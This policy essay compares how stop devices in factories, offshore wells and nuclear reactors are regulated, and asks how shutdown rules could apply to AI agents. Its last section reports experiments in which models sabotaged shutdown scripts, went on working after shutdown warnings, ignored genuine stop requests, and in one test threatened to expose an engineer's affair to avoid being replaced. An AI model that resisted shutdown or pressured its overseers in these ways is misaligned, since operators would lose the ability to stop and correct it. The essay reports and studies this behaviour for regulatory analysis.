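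At Macondo the ram closed on the pipe but didn't seal the well. Forensic examiners found that the drill pipe was off-centre, which kept the blades from closing fully, as reported in Dittrick (2011), *DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP released*. The blades stopped 1.4 inches or less apart, according to gCaptain, and 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped through the gap. E&P's *Deepwater Horizon Disaster Could Drive BOP Redesign* adds that the blades did not span the whole bore, so a crushed piece of pipe lodged between the rams. The ram also paired one straight blade with one V-shaped blade, which is weaker than using two V-shaped blades.

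Investigators disagreed about what had bent the pipe. The forensic examiners attributed it to the force of the blowout, and the US Chemical Safety Board to the crew's attempt to control the well. The crew closed another set of rams around the outside of the pipe, which briefly sealed the well but created a large difference between the pressure inside the pipe and the pressure outside it. If the board is right, this difference buckled the pipe and pushed it out of the blades' effective reach, so the use of one safety device helped to defeat another.

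The controls also had faults. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill* lists two cases of miswiring and two backup battery failures. The forensic examiners had attributed the failure to design, not maintenance, but that conclusion looks too simple given the board's findings.

On either account, the permit rule covered whether the blades could cut a pipe placed between them, but not whether a blowout would leave the pipe there. A workshop test with the pipe held in position could not have shown whether it would.

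In October 2010 the regulator began requiring an independent third party to verify that a blowout preventer's shear rams could cut any drill pipe in the hole at the expected pressure. Engineers could reasonably certify this because it was a narrower claim than the one OSHA had wanted from its press validators. In 2016 a broader rule required subsea blowout preventers to have two shear rams and a mechanism to position the pipe within the blades, and gave companies several years to comply. Regulators relaxed parts of that rule in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

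The United States responded largely with more detailed equipment requirements, whereas Britain had required operators to write safety plans after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988.

Testing has improved less than the equipment rules have. BSEE (2023) reported that every study of shear rams since the accident had been done without the well flowing. The tests therefore left out the effect of the fast, high-pressure flow that the device has to overcome in a blowout. The agency looked for facilities that could run a more realistic test and gathered information on their prices. Thirteen years after the accident, regulators still lacked direct evidence of how the device performs in the situation for which they require it.

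### Emergency shutdown in nuclear reactors

A pressurised water reactor has an emergency shutdown, called a trip or scram, that should work even if the electricity fails. Electromagnets hold control rods above the reactor's core. To stop the reactor, a circuit breaker cuts the magnets' current and the rods fall in, absorbing the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

At Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, opening either of two breakers would shut down the reactor. On February 25, 1983, the automatic safety system signaled both breakers to open, and neither did. The operators shut the reactor down manually within about half a minute. The manual control worked because it also powered a separate coil in each breaker that the automatic signal did not use.

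Investigators then learned that the same failure had occurred three days earlier. That time, an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the shutdown looked normal and nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

Small devices in the breakers should have released when their current stopped, but they stuck, largely because of poor maintenance and lubrication. The second breaker gave little extra protection because it contained the same part and received the same maintenance.

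Suppose each of two breakers fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both breakers would fail together only once in a million attempts. But if one failure in ten came from a shared cause, such as bad lubrication, both would fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. That is a hundred times as often, even though each breaker's own failure rate is unchanged.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had debated the danger of a failed trip for more than a decade. In 1984 it adopted 10 CFR 50.62, which requires backup equipment that differs from the normal trip system and works independently of it. The requirements vary with the design of the reactor:

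- Plants like Salem need separate equipment that shuts down the turbine and starts an emergency supply of cooling water if the normal trip fails.
- Pressurised water reactors from the other two American manufacturers need this as well as a different way of releasing the rods.
- Boiling water reactors need another way of inserting the rods, a system that injects a neutron-absorbing boron solution, and an automatic cut-off for the pumps that circulate water through the core.

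At plants like Salem, the backup limits the damage and gives operators time to stop the chain reaction, but it isn't a second way to stop it. The commission separately had these plants connect the automatic signal to the coil that had shut down Salem's reactor.

The rule requires the backup to be independent of the normal system only from the sensor output to the equipment that acts, so the two may share sensors. A bad reading could still cause both to respond incorrectly.

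This rule is means-based, and the conditions favour that approach because the possible harm is severe and engineers already knew how to build the equipment. Automatic trips fail so rarely that it is impossible to tell from the record whether the rule has prevented an accident.

### Load, independence and motive

The five cases differ in technology and in the kind of rule, but three properties of the device explain most of what went wrong.

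| Device | Tested in conditions like an emergency? | Independent of what it stops? | Did users have a reason to defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Yes; the worker can check that the machine won't start | Yes; one worker holds the key | Yes; it takes time on short repairs |
| Interlocked guard | Yes; it operates in daily use | Partly; anyone at the machine can tamper with it | Yes; it hinders setup and fault-finding |
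| Light curtain that starts a press | Yes; it operates on every cycle | No; it relies on the press's only brake and clutch | Little; the press won't run without it |
| Blowout preventer | No; the well was not flowing in tests | No; the blowout or the response to it moved the pipe | Little, though operators often skipped tests |
| Reactor trip breakers | Partly; staff missed a real failure | Partly; both breakers shared a fault | No |

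Testing under realistic load matters most for devices that people rarely use. A worker soon notices if a light curtain stops working, because the press depends on it. A shear ram may sit on the sea floor for years before anyone needs it, and the forces on it then may be unlike any it met in the workshop. An equivalent test for an AI stop mechanism would halt an agent with many tasks under way, since stopping an idle one shows much less.

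A stop device needs more than a separate switch to be independent. The Macondo ram was separate from the well, but its success depended on the position of the well's own pipe. The press curtain was an independent sensor, but it relied on the press's own brake. Salem's two breakers shared the same weakness. An inspector who only counted devices would have missed all three problems. It would be more useful to trace everything the stop device needs in order to work and identify which of those things the emergency could take away. For software, those would include any files or accounts that the AI system itself can change.

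The factory cases differ from the others because workers often had something to gain from defeating an interlock, and their managers sometimes did too, whereas nobody at Salem wanted the breakers to stick. More inspections may not help much, because a worker can restore the guard before the inspector arrives. About 72% of the German respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as controls that detect tampering, and 67% chose a clear commitment from management.

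These cases probably make stop devices look worse than they are, because investigators write long reports about a preventer that fails, while a guard that saves somebody's hand usually produces no report. The cases are better evidence of how devices fail than of how often they fail.

A stop device that often halts a machine gets plenty of testing, but the interruptions give workers a reason to disable it. A device that almost never operates avoids this problem, but its faults can stay hidden until an emergency. Regulators can reduce this conflict by requiring full tests on a schedule, at times when stopping is least disruptive, although tests at quiet times are also less like an emergency.

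## When do rules that require a safety plan work, and how are the styles combined?

A regulator who writes a rule about a stop device has to foresee what could defeat the device. The permit rule for the Macondo well did not account for a drill pipe that had moved out of reach of the blades meant to cut it. A rule that requires a safety plan leaves the firm to look for such problems, because the firm knows its equipment better than the regulator does.

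According to the National Academies committee, disasters in hazardous industries often come from combinations of small faults that differ from site to site. The committee draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such disasters "normal accidents" because parts of a complex system are always failing, and occasionally two individually harmless failures combine to get past the safety devices.

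An AI service could have an accident like this even when every part works as designed. Suppose an operator halts an agent, and a monitoring program that keeps the company's services running finds the agent down and restarts it. A legislature would probably never think of the monitor, but an engineer at the company who traced what happens after a stop might well find it.

### From a list of hazards to an audit

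Since the Deepwater Horizon disaster, American offshore oil operators have had to run what the regulator calls a safety and environmental management system. The regulator had encouraged a voluntary version since the mid-1990s and proposed a compulsory one in 2006, but finalised the rule only in October 2010, six months after the explosion. Its main steps are typical of management rules, and they translate fairly easily to AI agents:

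1. **Identify the hazards.** An oil operator has to make a formal analysis of the hazards of its facilities and activities. An AI company would look for every way an agent could go on acting after a stop order, including automatic restarts, copies and tasks the agent had handed to other software.
2. **Write a plan.** The operator writes procedures for working safely. The AI company would decide who may order a stop, how staff carry it out and what condition the agent's work should be left in.
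3. **Carry it out.** The operator trains its staff to follow the procedures. The AI company would do the same, and would also fix the restart problem it had found.
4. **Check.** The operator investigates incidents. The AI company would rehearse stops and look into any that were slow or failed.
5. **Revise.** The operator needs a written procedure for managing changes. The AI company would repeat its analysis when it changed the model or the software around it.
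6. **Open the records.** An accredited outside auditor checks the oil operator's programme, and one could check the AI company's in the same way.

Some management rules require only the plan and let the firm decide whether to act on it. Legislators must also choose how detailed the plan has to be and who can read it. A company could complete all six steps and still have an agent that keeps running, if its engineers missed the monitor.

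### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the British sector of the North Sea and killed 167 people. Gas from the pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms fed the fire. Britain's response had two parts.

In 1989, while a public inquiry was still under way, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines at offshore installations. This was a means rule, and it suited the problem because people knew by then that a pipeline could feed a fire on a platform, and engineers knew that a valve close to the platform could cut off the flow.

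In 1990 the inquiry recommended a management rule with an extra step, and the government adopted it in 1992. Each operator had to write a safety case, a document that sets out the installation's major hazards and argues, with evidence, that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator then had to persuade the regulator to accept the safety case, and could not operate without an accepted one. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, whereas under an ordinary management rule a firm can usually carry on until an inspector finds fault with its plan.

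Britain had applied some of the same principles to hazardous sites on land since 1984, but not offshore. Barrell (1992) wrote that the new offshore rules went considerably further in some important respects.

The safety cases took much longer than the valves. Operators had until November 30, 1995, more than seven years after the fire. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, that was too little time to make all the needed improvements. The regulator therefore accepted many cases based on a continuing improvement programme, and some of those programmes included unfinished analysis as well as hardware. If the government had left pipeline valves for each operator to consider in its safety case, some platforms might have waited years for them.

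Paterson, in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, notes that the Deepwater Horizon disaster led to calls for the United States to adopt something closer to the British regime. Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, describes the American rule of 2010 as mimicking many of the principles of the North Sea safety case. But the American rule relies on audits of the operator's programme and, unlike the British regime, does not require the regulator's acceptance.

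The paper *Lessons from the North Sea* opposes bringing safety cases to America, partly because of their secrecy. A British safety case can run to several hundred pages, and the paper reports that only company officials, regulators and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives may read all of it. The paper also argues that American law would not allow the level of risk that the British system tolerates.

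Keeping safety plans secret is easier to defend for AI shutdown. If a company published exactly how it would halt a model, the description could end up in the training data for its later models, and it would help anyone planning to steal a model and run it. If the plan were secret, the public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, as it does with British oil platforms. A company could publish a summary and give the regulator the rest.

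### Evidence from pollution and fruit juice

Management rules have some of the better evidence in this field, though not in the industries where regulators most want it. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories covered by these laws with factories elsewhere, using repeated observations of just over 31,000 factories. Covered factories cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it produced less waste.

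Bennear compared changes over time, so her result does not simply reflect factories that were cleaner to begin with. But the 14 states may have been pressing polluters in other ways in the same years. Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, studied large companies' facilities from 1991 to 2001 and tried to separate the effects of different state policies. She found that toxic waste laws reduced releases, and that facilities adopted more prevention measures in states with mandatory planning and reporting. The effects differed by policy. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted such programmes and how they designed them, and also found strong evidence that the programmes can affect pollution.

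Bennear and Ramirez Harrington both rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own releases. This is a serious weakness, because a plant can improve its figures by reporting less. A plant that plans carefully may also discover releases it had overlooked, and reporting them would make the law look less effective than it was.

Food safety provides a result that does not depend on firms' own reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires juice processors to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). A processor works out where germs could get into the juice, finds the steps at which it can control them, sets limits for those steps and keeps records showing that it stayed within them.

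In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used public health data on outbreaks of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They compared the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in illnesses from other food, so that they would not credit the rule with a general improvement in food safety. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

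The second claim looks less secure given the cost per illness prevented. The FDA had expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, or between $45,000 and $50,000 for each illness prevented. Few cases of food poisoning cost that much. The benefits could still exceed the costs if some of the illnesses were severe, or if each recorded illness represented many unreported ones, as is common with food poisoning.

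The rule's success may also be due to something other than planning. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that the solution for juice "was not HACCP, it was pasteurization", meaning heat treatment. The juice rule also included an outcome requirement, that processors cut the most dangerous germs by a factor of 100,000. Minor and Parrett measured the effect of the whole rule, so their estimate is good evidence for the combination but cannot separate the benefit of planning from that of the required kill rate.

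### American and North Sea oil platforms

The National Academies committee compared offshore regulation in the United States, Britain and Norway, and found less difference than the common contrast between American prescription and North Sea flexibility suggests. Regulators in all three countries use every type of rule. According to the National Academies slides on the report, the density of rules is similar in the North Sea and the United States, although the broader emphasis differs.

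The committee did find that North Sea regulators collaborate more with industry than American regulators do. In Britain and Norway, offshore workers also have formal roles in developing, reviewing and implementing safety rules, whereas American offshore workers are not unionised. The committee was unsure whether management rules need this collaboration to work.

Britain's offshore accident figures are lower than America's, but the two are not directly comparable. Britain averaged about 0.7 deaths and 40 severe injuries a year from 2007 to 2015, while American waters averaged nearly 4 deaths and 241 injuries a year from 2009 to 2016. The American figures include helicopter crashes and the British ones do not. The 11 Deepwater Horizon deaths alone add about 1.4 a year to the American average. Neither country's figures are adjusted for the number of people at work. The National Academies committee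 said it did not intend to judge which country's regime worked better.

Major accidents are so rare that a regulator can hardly tell whether a management rule is preventing them or the industry has been lucky. The committee suggests that regulators and firms collect data on near misses, which are more frequent. Near misses may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to support a legal limit, but they can show a firm where its plan is weak. A company that runs thousands of AI agents could collect such data easily, because it stops some of them every day and could record each stop that was late, partial or reversed.

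### How plans turn into paperwork

The US offshore regulator at first let operators audit their own safety programmes. Officials told the committee that operators were more interested in documenting their programmes than in applying them, and tended to adopt standardised programmes instead of writing ones that fitted their own operations. The regulator then required outside audits.

Management rules are most prone to fail when an operator buys a standard plan and satisfies the paperwork without doing the thinking that justifies the rule. An AI company, for example, might copy "authorised staff can terminate all instances" from a template without checking what restarts them.

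Effort can also fade after a good start. A firm may do its hazard analysis carefully in the first year, have no accidents, and by the fifth year just change the date on the old document. The committee lists the difficulty of sustaining motivation for continuous improvement as one drawback of these rules. After major accidents, American pipeline regulators found that some operators had programmes with serious deficiencies or had not carried out their programmes properly.

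Rules that require a safety plan call for skills that firms and regulators don't need under other rules. An inspector with a checklist can see whether a warning sign is yellow, but an inspector judging a management system has to decide whether the firm has appropriate ways of finding and controlling all its significant hazards, which takes a good understanding of the operation. The US offshore regulator usually spent only a few hours on each inspection, and many of its inspectors had never needed this kind of knowledge. The agency also struggled to recruit and keep engineers because the industry paid much more than the government did. An AI regulator would probably have the same difficulty, though the largest AI developers have the staff to write serious plans.

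A regulator can delegate some of this work to private bodies. The American offshore agency could not accredit auditors itself, so it gave that job to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. Under California's recent recommendations, the state would license the testers itself. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed giving developers some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified them.

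Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a fuller version called regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. They might also compete to be lenient, since the companies choose whom to pay. The government could prevent this only if it could measure the results itself, as it must under an outcome rule. For a stop mechanism, officials could check a private regulator's work by ordering a surprise shutdown at a company it oversees.

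### Is AI too varied for fixed rules?

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that management rules should be the main way of regulating AI. They compare fixed rules to roadside guardrails, which work because the builder knows where the road goes. AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to know its path in advance.

They argue that any rule generalises about the things it covers, so it needs a fairly stable class of products with problems whose causes people understand. AI systems differ in design, training data and use, and a single general-purpose model can serve millions of purposes. They give the example of a rule that bans developers from using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by postcode, and the ban might also stop developers from using data on race to find and correct the problem.

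Their objection applies to outcome rules as well as means rules. They doubt that a uniform performance test could work for general-purpose models, though they accept one for an AI system with a narrow job, such as braking a car. They propose that developers identify possible harms, test for them, monitor their systems and keep people involved throughout. They also propose outside audits, because they expect that firms would otherwise follow these steps only superficially.

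They do allow fixed rules on particular points where good practice is already clear. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to a user who asks how to harm themselves. Shutdown consists of several tasks, and good practice is clearer for some than for others.

A means-based rule suits cutting off an agent's computing power and network access, because the problem is specific and the remedy works the same way whether the agent writes software or books flights. The variety that worries Coglianese and Crum lies mostly in what models do, and the power supply does not depend on that.

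What counts as a safe state at shutdown depends on what the AI agent is doing. An agent that is moving money between accounts should probably complete or reverse the current transfer before it stops, while one that is attacking a computer network should stop at once. No regulator could list the right final state for every use, so rules for this part of shutdown should require a safety plan.

A regulator can require a hotline message because developers know how to produce one reliably. A resistance ban also specifies the right response to a recognisable request, but developers have no equally dependable way to make a capable model accept a stop request in the middle of any task, and stop requests can arrive in far more situations than questions about self-harm. A duty to train and test models to accept stop requests, and to keep improving the tests, would suit present knowledge better than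 a fixed pass mark.

The proposal also has a gap that the leash metaphor obscures. A leash holds a dog that has stopped obeying, but plans, audits and human attention can't hold a disobedient AI system unless somebody can cut it off. Coglianese and Crum consider an AI tool that defies its developer, like a dog refusing its handler's orders. For riskier tools they suggest closer monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or requiring the regulator to approve the plan. Requiring approval would be close to requiring a safety case. A required stop mechanism would supply the physical restraint that these measures lack.

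One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows why human oversight is not enough. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her consistently. The human driver, who was there to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. A reviewer might also have asked what the car would do if the driver was not looking.

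### Starting with principles and tightening later

The right rule may change as people learn more. *From Principles to Rules* recommends that governments begin by requiring developers of the most capable AI systems to follow broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how they do so, and quickly build up the regulator's expertise. The rules should probably become more specific over time. The paper accepts that legislators could already write some requirements as detailed rules.

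The paper lists several assumptions that the advice depends on, including that people understand the risks poorly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These assumptions hold fairly well for shutdown resistance but are less convincing for cutting off computing power, so a detailed rule could come sooner there.

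The paper also assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's and that regulators have limited expertise and information. A broad principle gives such a developer a lot of room, and such a regulator may not notice how the developer uses it. The paper's answer is close oversight, so the approach is weakest at the start, before the government has built up the expertise to provide it.

American pipeline rules have roughly followed the path the paper recommends. Their requirements for operators' safety programmes have become more detailed, partly because accidents exposed poor programmes. Canadian officials said that the public and politicians tend to demand more detailed rules after a major accident. This suggests that rules often tighten in response to disasters rather than because knowledge steadily grows.

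Congress once tried to make offshore law tighten as technology improved. It told the Secretary of the Interior to require the "best available and safest technologies" that were economically feasible, and let the Secretary decide which ones qualified. By the time of a 2018 National Academies report, the agency's new process for choosing these technologies had identified only a few candidates for further review. A shutdown law that relies on later tightening would be safer with a fixed date for the first review and a default rule that applies if the regulator misses that date.

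### How laws join the styles

The National Academies committee found that regulators usually combine management rules with narrower ones. European Union laws, including the AI Act, often set a general requirement and leave the technical detail to a standard. Under the AI Act, European standards bodies draft "harmonised standards". Once the European Commission has published the reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

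A standard for the stop-button clause in Article 14 might specify how quickly a system must halt and how its designers should test the control. A provider could follow the standard and be presumed to comply with the clause, or use another method and prove that overseers can halt the system safely. Authorities could still challenge a product that met the standard but turned out to be unsafe.

This arrangement gives certainty to firms that want it and leaves room for new methods. But it also lets committees of technical experts, many of them from industry, decide much of what the law means in practice, and these committees can be slow. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards, which was one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

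American offshore regulators make more of their standards compulsory. Their rules refer to more than 100 industry standards, including one that blowout preventers must meet. Other rules leave the method open. Well casings, for example, must be adequately centred in the hole so that cement can surround them. Industry standards recommend a conventional device for this, but an operator may use something else that works.

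Sometimes the purpose of a means rule is uniformity. American rules specify yellow signs with black lettering to warn of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, so that workers recognise the warning on any rig. A shutdown rule could similarly require every company to use the same format for signed stop requests, which would help a model that works with other firms' systems tell a real order from a forged one.

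| How the rules combine | Existing example | A version for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Broad requirement with an optional standard | EU harmonised standards | Agents must halt in a safe state; a company that meets the standard is presumed to comply |
| Requirement with a compulsory standard | US blowout preventers | Every data centre running agents must meet a set standard for cut-off controls |
| Means rule beside an outcome rule | Tanker ballast tanks and discharge limits | An independent cut-off, plus a timed test of the agent's response |
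| Means rule first, accepted plan later | British pipeline valves and safety cases | A cut-off now, and a shutdown plan that the regulator must accept by a set date |
| Management rule backed by liability | US offshore safety programmes and liability for oil spills | A shutdown plan, plus payment for harm if the plan fails |

Combined rules can cover each other's weaknesses. For example, a tanker's ballast tanks still limit pollution when the crew bypasses the oil monitor. But combining rules can also give a firm an excuse, if it can argue that the law required only that it install the device. The legislature should say whether meeting one rule counts as a defence under the other. The EU's presumption treats the company as compliant until somebody proves otherwise.

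### What AI developers' plans contain on loss of control

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses and reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

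The law therefore lets a company weaken its own plan, as long as it does so publicly. A British platform operator, by contrast, needs the regulator to accept any major change to its safety case.

The EU code comes somewhat closer to a safety case. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. But the company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

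Neither text expressly requires the framework to include a tested ability to halt a model. Developers' own frameworks address the subject to different degrees. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them, modify them or shut them down. It also said that it conducts its own safety case reviews before releasing models that reach certain levels of capability, and that it would extend these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research and set no threshold for it that would trigger specific protections.

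These plans concentrate on whether a model could become able or inclined to escape control. They tend to cover the practical steps for stopping one in less detail, such as who may give the order and what might restart the system. A regulator could require both under the existing approach by adding a rehearsed shutdown to what every framework must include. The auditor could then watch the rehearsal as well as read the plan.

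## Can compliance with a ban on resisting shutdown be measured?

An auditor who watches a company rehearse a shutdown learns whether that shutdown worked. Under a ban on shutdown resistance, the company would also have to show that its AI system will accept stop requests that nobody has rehearsed, which is harder. Since 2025, researchers have tested how models respond to shutdown. They can easily count instances of resistance, but the count depends heavily on the wording of the instructions and the definition of resistance, and it may also change if the model recognises that it is being tested.

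### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. It gave a model easy maths problems in a simulated computer environment, and the model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. A model that accepted the shutdown could not finish its task. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

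Palisade later tested 13 models and published the results in a journal in 2026. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems after the warning. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

The researchers then added an instruction to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction explained that shutdown came before the current task, and to 2% when it said that shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction".

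News Ghana reports that Grok 4's resistance rose to 97% when Palisade moved the command to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's messages. Developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority than the user's messages, so the rise is hard to explain.

A participant in a week-long project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated part of Palisade's work using its code. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, although its system prompt told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade had found 23.4% in the same condition. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval was 8% to 22%, which just overlaps Palisade's interval.

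### Were the models resisting or finishing the job?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar environment, built to find out why models behaved this way. It reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. In only 7% of runs, the model went straight on after the warning to the command that would shut it down. This rose to 84% when the user's message said in advance that the model must comply with a shutdown, and to 100% when the message also made clear that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply.

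The model still complied every time when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. It did the same when the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each, and BlueDot's participant found none in 100 runs of o4-mini.

| Model and tester | No instruction to accept shutdown | Told to accept it | Told that it comes first |
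|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Palisade) | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| o3 (Palisade) | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Grok 4 (Palisade) | about 93% | 72% (97% in system prompt) | 67%, then 2% with the strongest wording |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| o4-mini (BlueDot) | – | 15% | 0% |

The figures are rates of resistance, but Google DeepMind used a stricter definition than the other two, so its row is not directly comparable with theirs.

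Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish what they took to be the main task, under instructions that didn't say which goal came first. It found no strong evidence of a survival drive but didn't rule one out. Palisade's results leave that possibility more open. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models in Palisade's follow-up resisted more often when they read that they would "never run again". Google DeepMind got its contrary result in runs where the instructions already put shutdown first, so both findings may be right.

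Readers who commented on Google DeepMind's post objected that the explanation concedes their main worry, because a model that notices it can't finish its task if someone turns it off, and acts on that, is reasoning as safety researchers have long predicted. They argued that explicit instructions suppress one symptom at a time and that future models may find the reasoning more compelling. One commenter answered that an agent whose goals come from its instructions is much easier to control than one with lasting goals of its own, because its operators can write the constraint into the instructions.

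Thorstad thinks the results justify much less alarm, and he cites Google DeepMind's findings. He asks whether the evidence shows that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions could cause an existential catastrophe. He points out that Palisade studied one harmless task and that only Grok 4 resisted for long when given clearer instructions. Supporters of a ban need to show much less, but their difficulty is that the same model can resist in nine runs out of ten or in none, depending on whether its customer adds one sentence to the instructions.

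### Newer models and signed stop requests

Biyani and colleagues ran the largest 2026 test. They sent stop requests to seven models in 150 tasks or sessions, trying six versions of the request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 trials. A signature check let the models confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

Overall, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a second set and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open-weight model, reached 11.7% on the second set.

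The researchers had first run the two sets of programming tasks without signatures, so the models could not check who had sent a request. Most rates were higher, some much higher. The table gives the results for the second set of tasks and the number of planted fake requests each model obeyed.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for planted fakes (of 32) |
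|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 complied with every genuine shutdown request when requests were signed, but ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when they were not. It was also very good at ignoring fake requests, so it may simply have distrusted unsigned messages. A regulator would have passed the model after testing only genuine signed requests, but failed it after testing without the signature system.

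Averages also hide the situations in which a model fails more often. In the real developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of all requests but 18.2% of plain requests to stop now. On the second set of tasks, its failure rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of the session to 2.9% for those near the end. A legal pass mark would therefore mean little unless the regulator also fixed the mix of requests and when in a session they arrive.

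### What a legal definition would have to settle

A ban that covered only deliberate resistance, as a criminal lawyer might expect, would be hard to enforce because nobody can reliably establish a model's motive. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons given in non-compliant responses, and on the first set of tasks 52.1% of those responses gave no justification. They warn that even a stated reason doesn't establish the underlying motivation. A rule that required proof of intent would therefore miss most of these cases. Since the duty falls on the company, the law can apply to what the system did, whatever its motive. Motive still matters when fixing the problem, because clearer instructions may correct a misunderstanding but are a poor remedy for a model that understood its instructions and carried on.

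In Palisade's basic set-up, a message announced a shutdown but nobody told the model to accept it. Legislators would disagree about whether what followed was resistance or the result of a badly written prompt. If the ban applied only after an explicit instruction, GPT-5 would have complied with it in Palisade's test. If it applied in every case, GPT-5 would have broken it about nine times in ten. Legislators also have to decide whether the developer who trained the model or the business that wrote the prompt is responsible when a prompt is vague. Requiring developers to build a standard shutdown instruction into every system would remove some of the ambiguity, though Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time with the instruction in the system prompt.

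On the second set of tasks, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the stop request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. A company could fairly argue that its agent should doubt strange messages, so the law needs a rule for agents that doubt a request. The rule could require an agent to pause and check, and treat carrying on without checking as a breach. However, checking doesn't always lead to stopping. In the real developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine.

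Studies of shutdown resistance differ in whether they count failed attempts. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including looking at the shutdown script and trying to save the answers first. Under early versions of its clarified instructions, Gemini sometimes did nothing at all, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, and a strict scorer would mark that as a failure. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and counted the ones they tried to issue. A failed attempt gives a safety regulator valuable evidence about what the system may do when the obstacle is weaker, so there is a good case for making companies report failed attempts even if the law fines them only for successful ones.

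Resistance can also begin before anyone orders a shutdown. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and that he was having an affair. News Ghana reports that the model threatened to expose him in about 84% of runs. The test left the model few gentler ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a ban that applied only after a stop order wouldn't cover the threat. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem separately requires that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. Biyani and colleagues accept that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score on their test.

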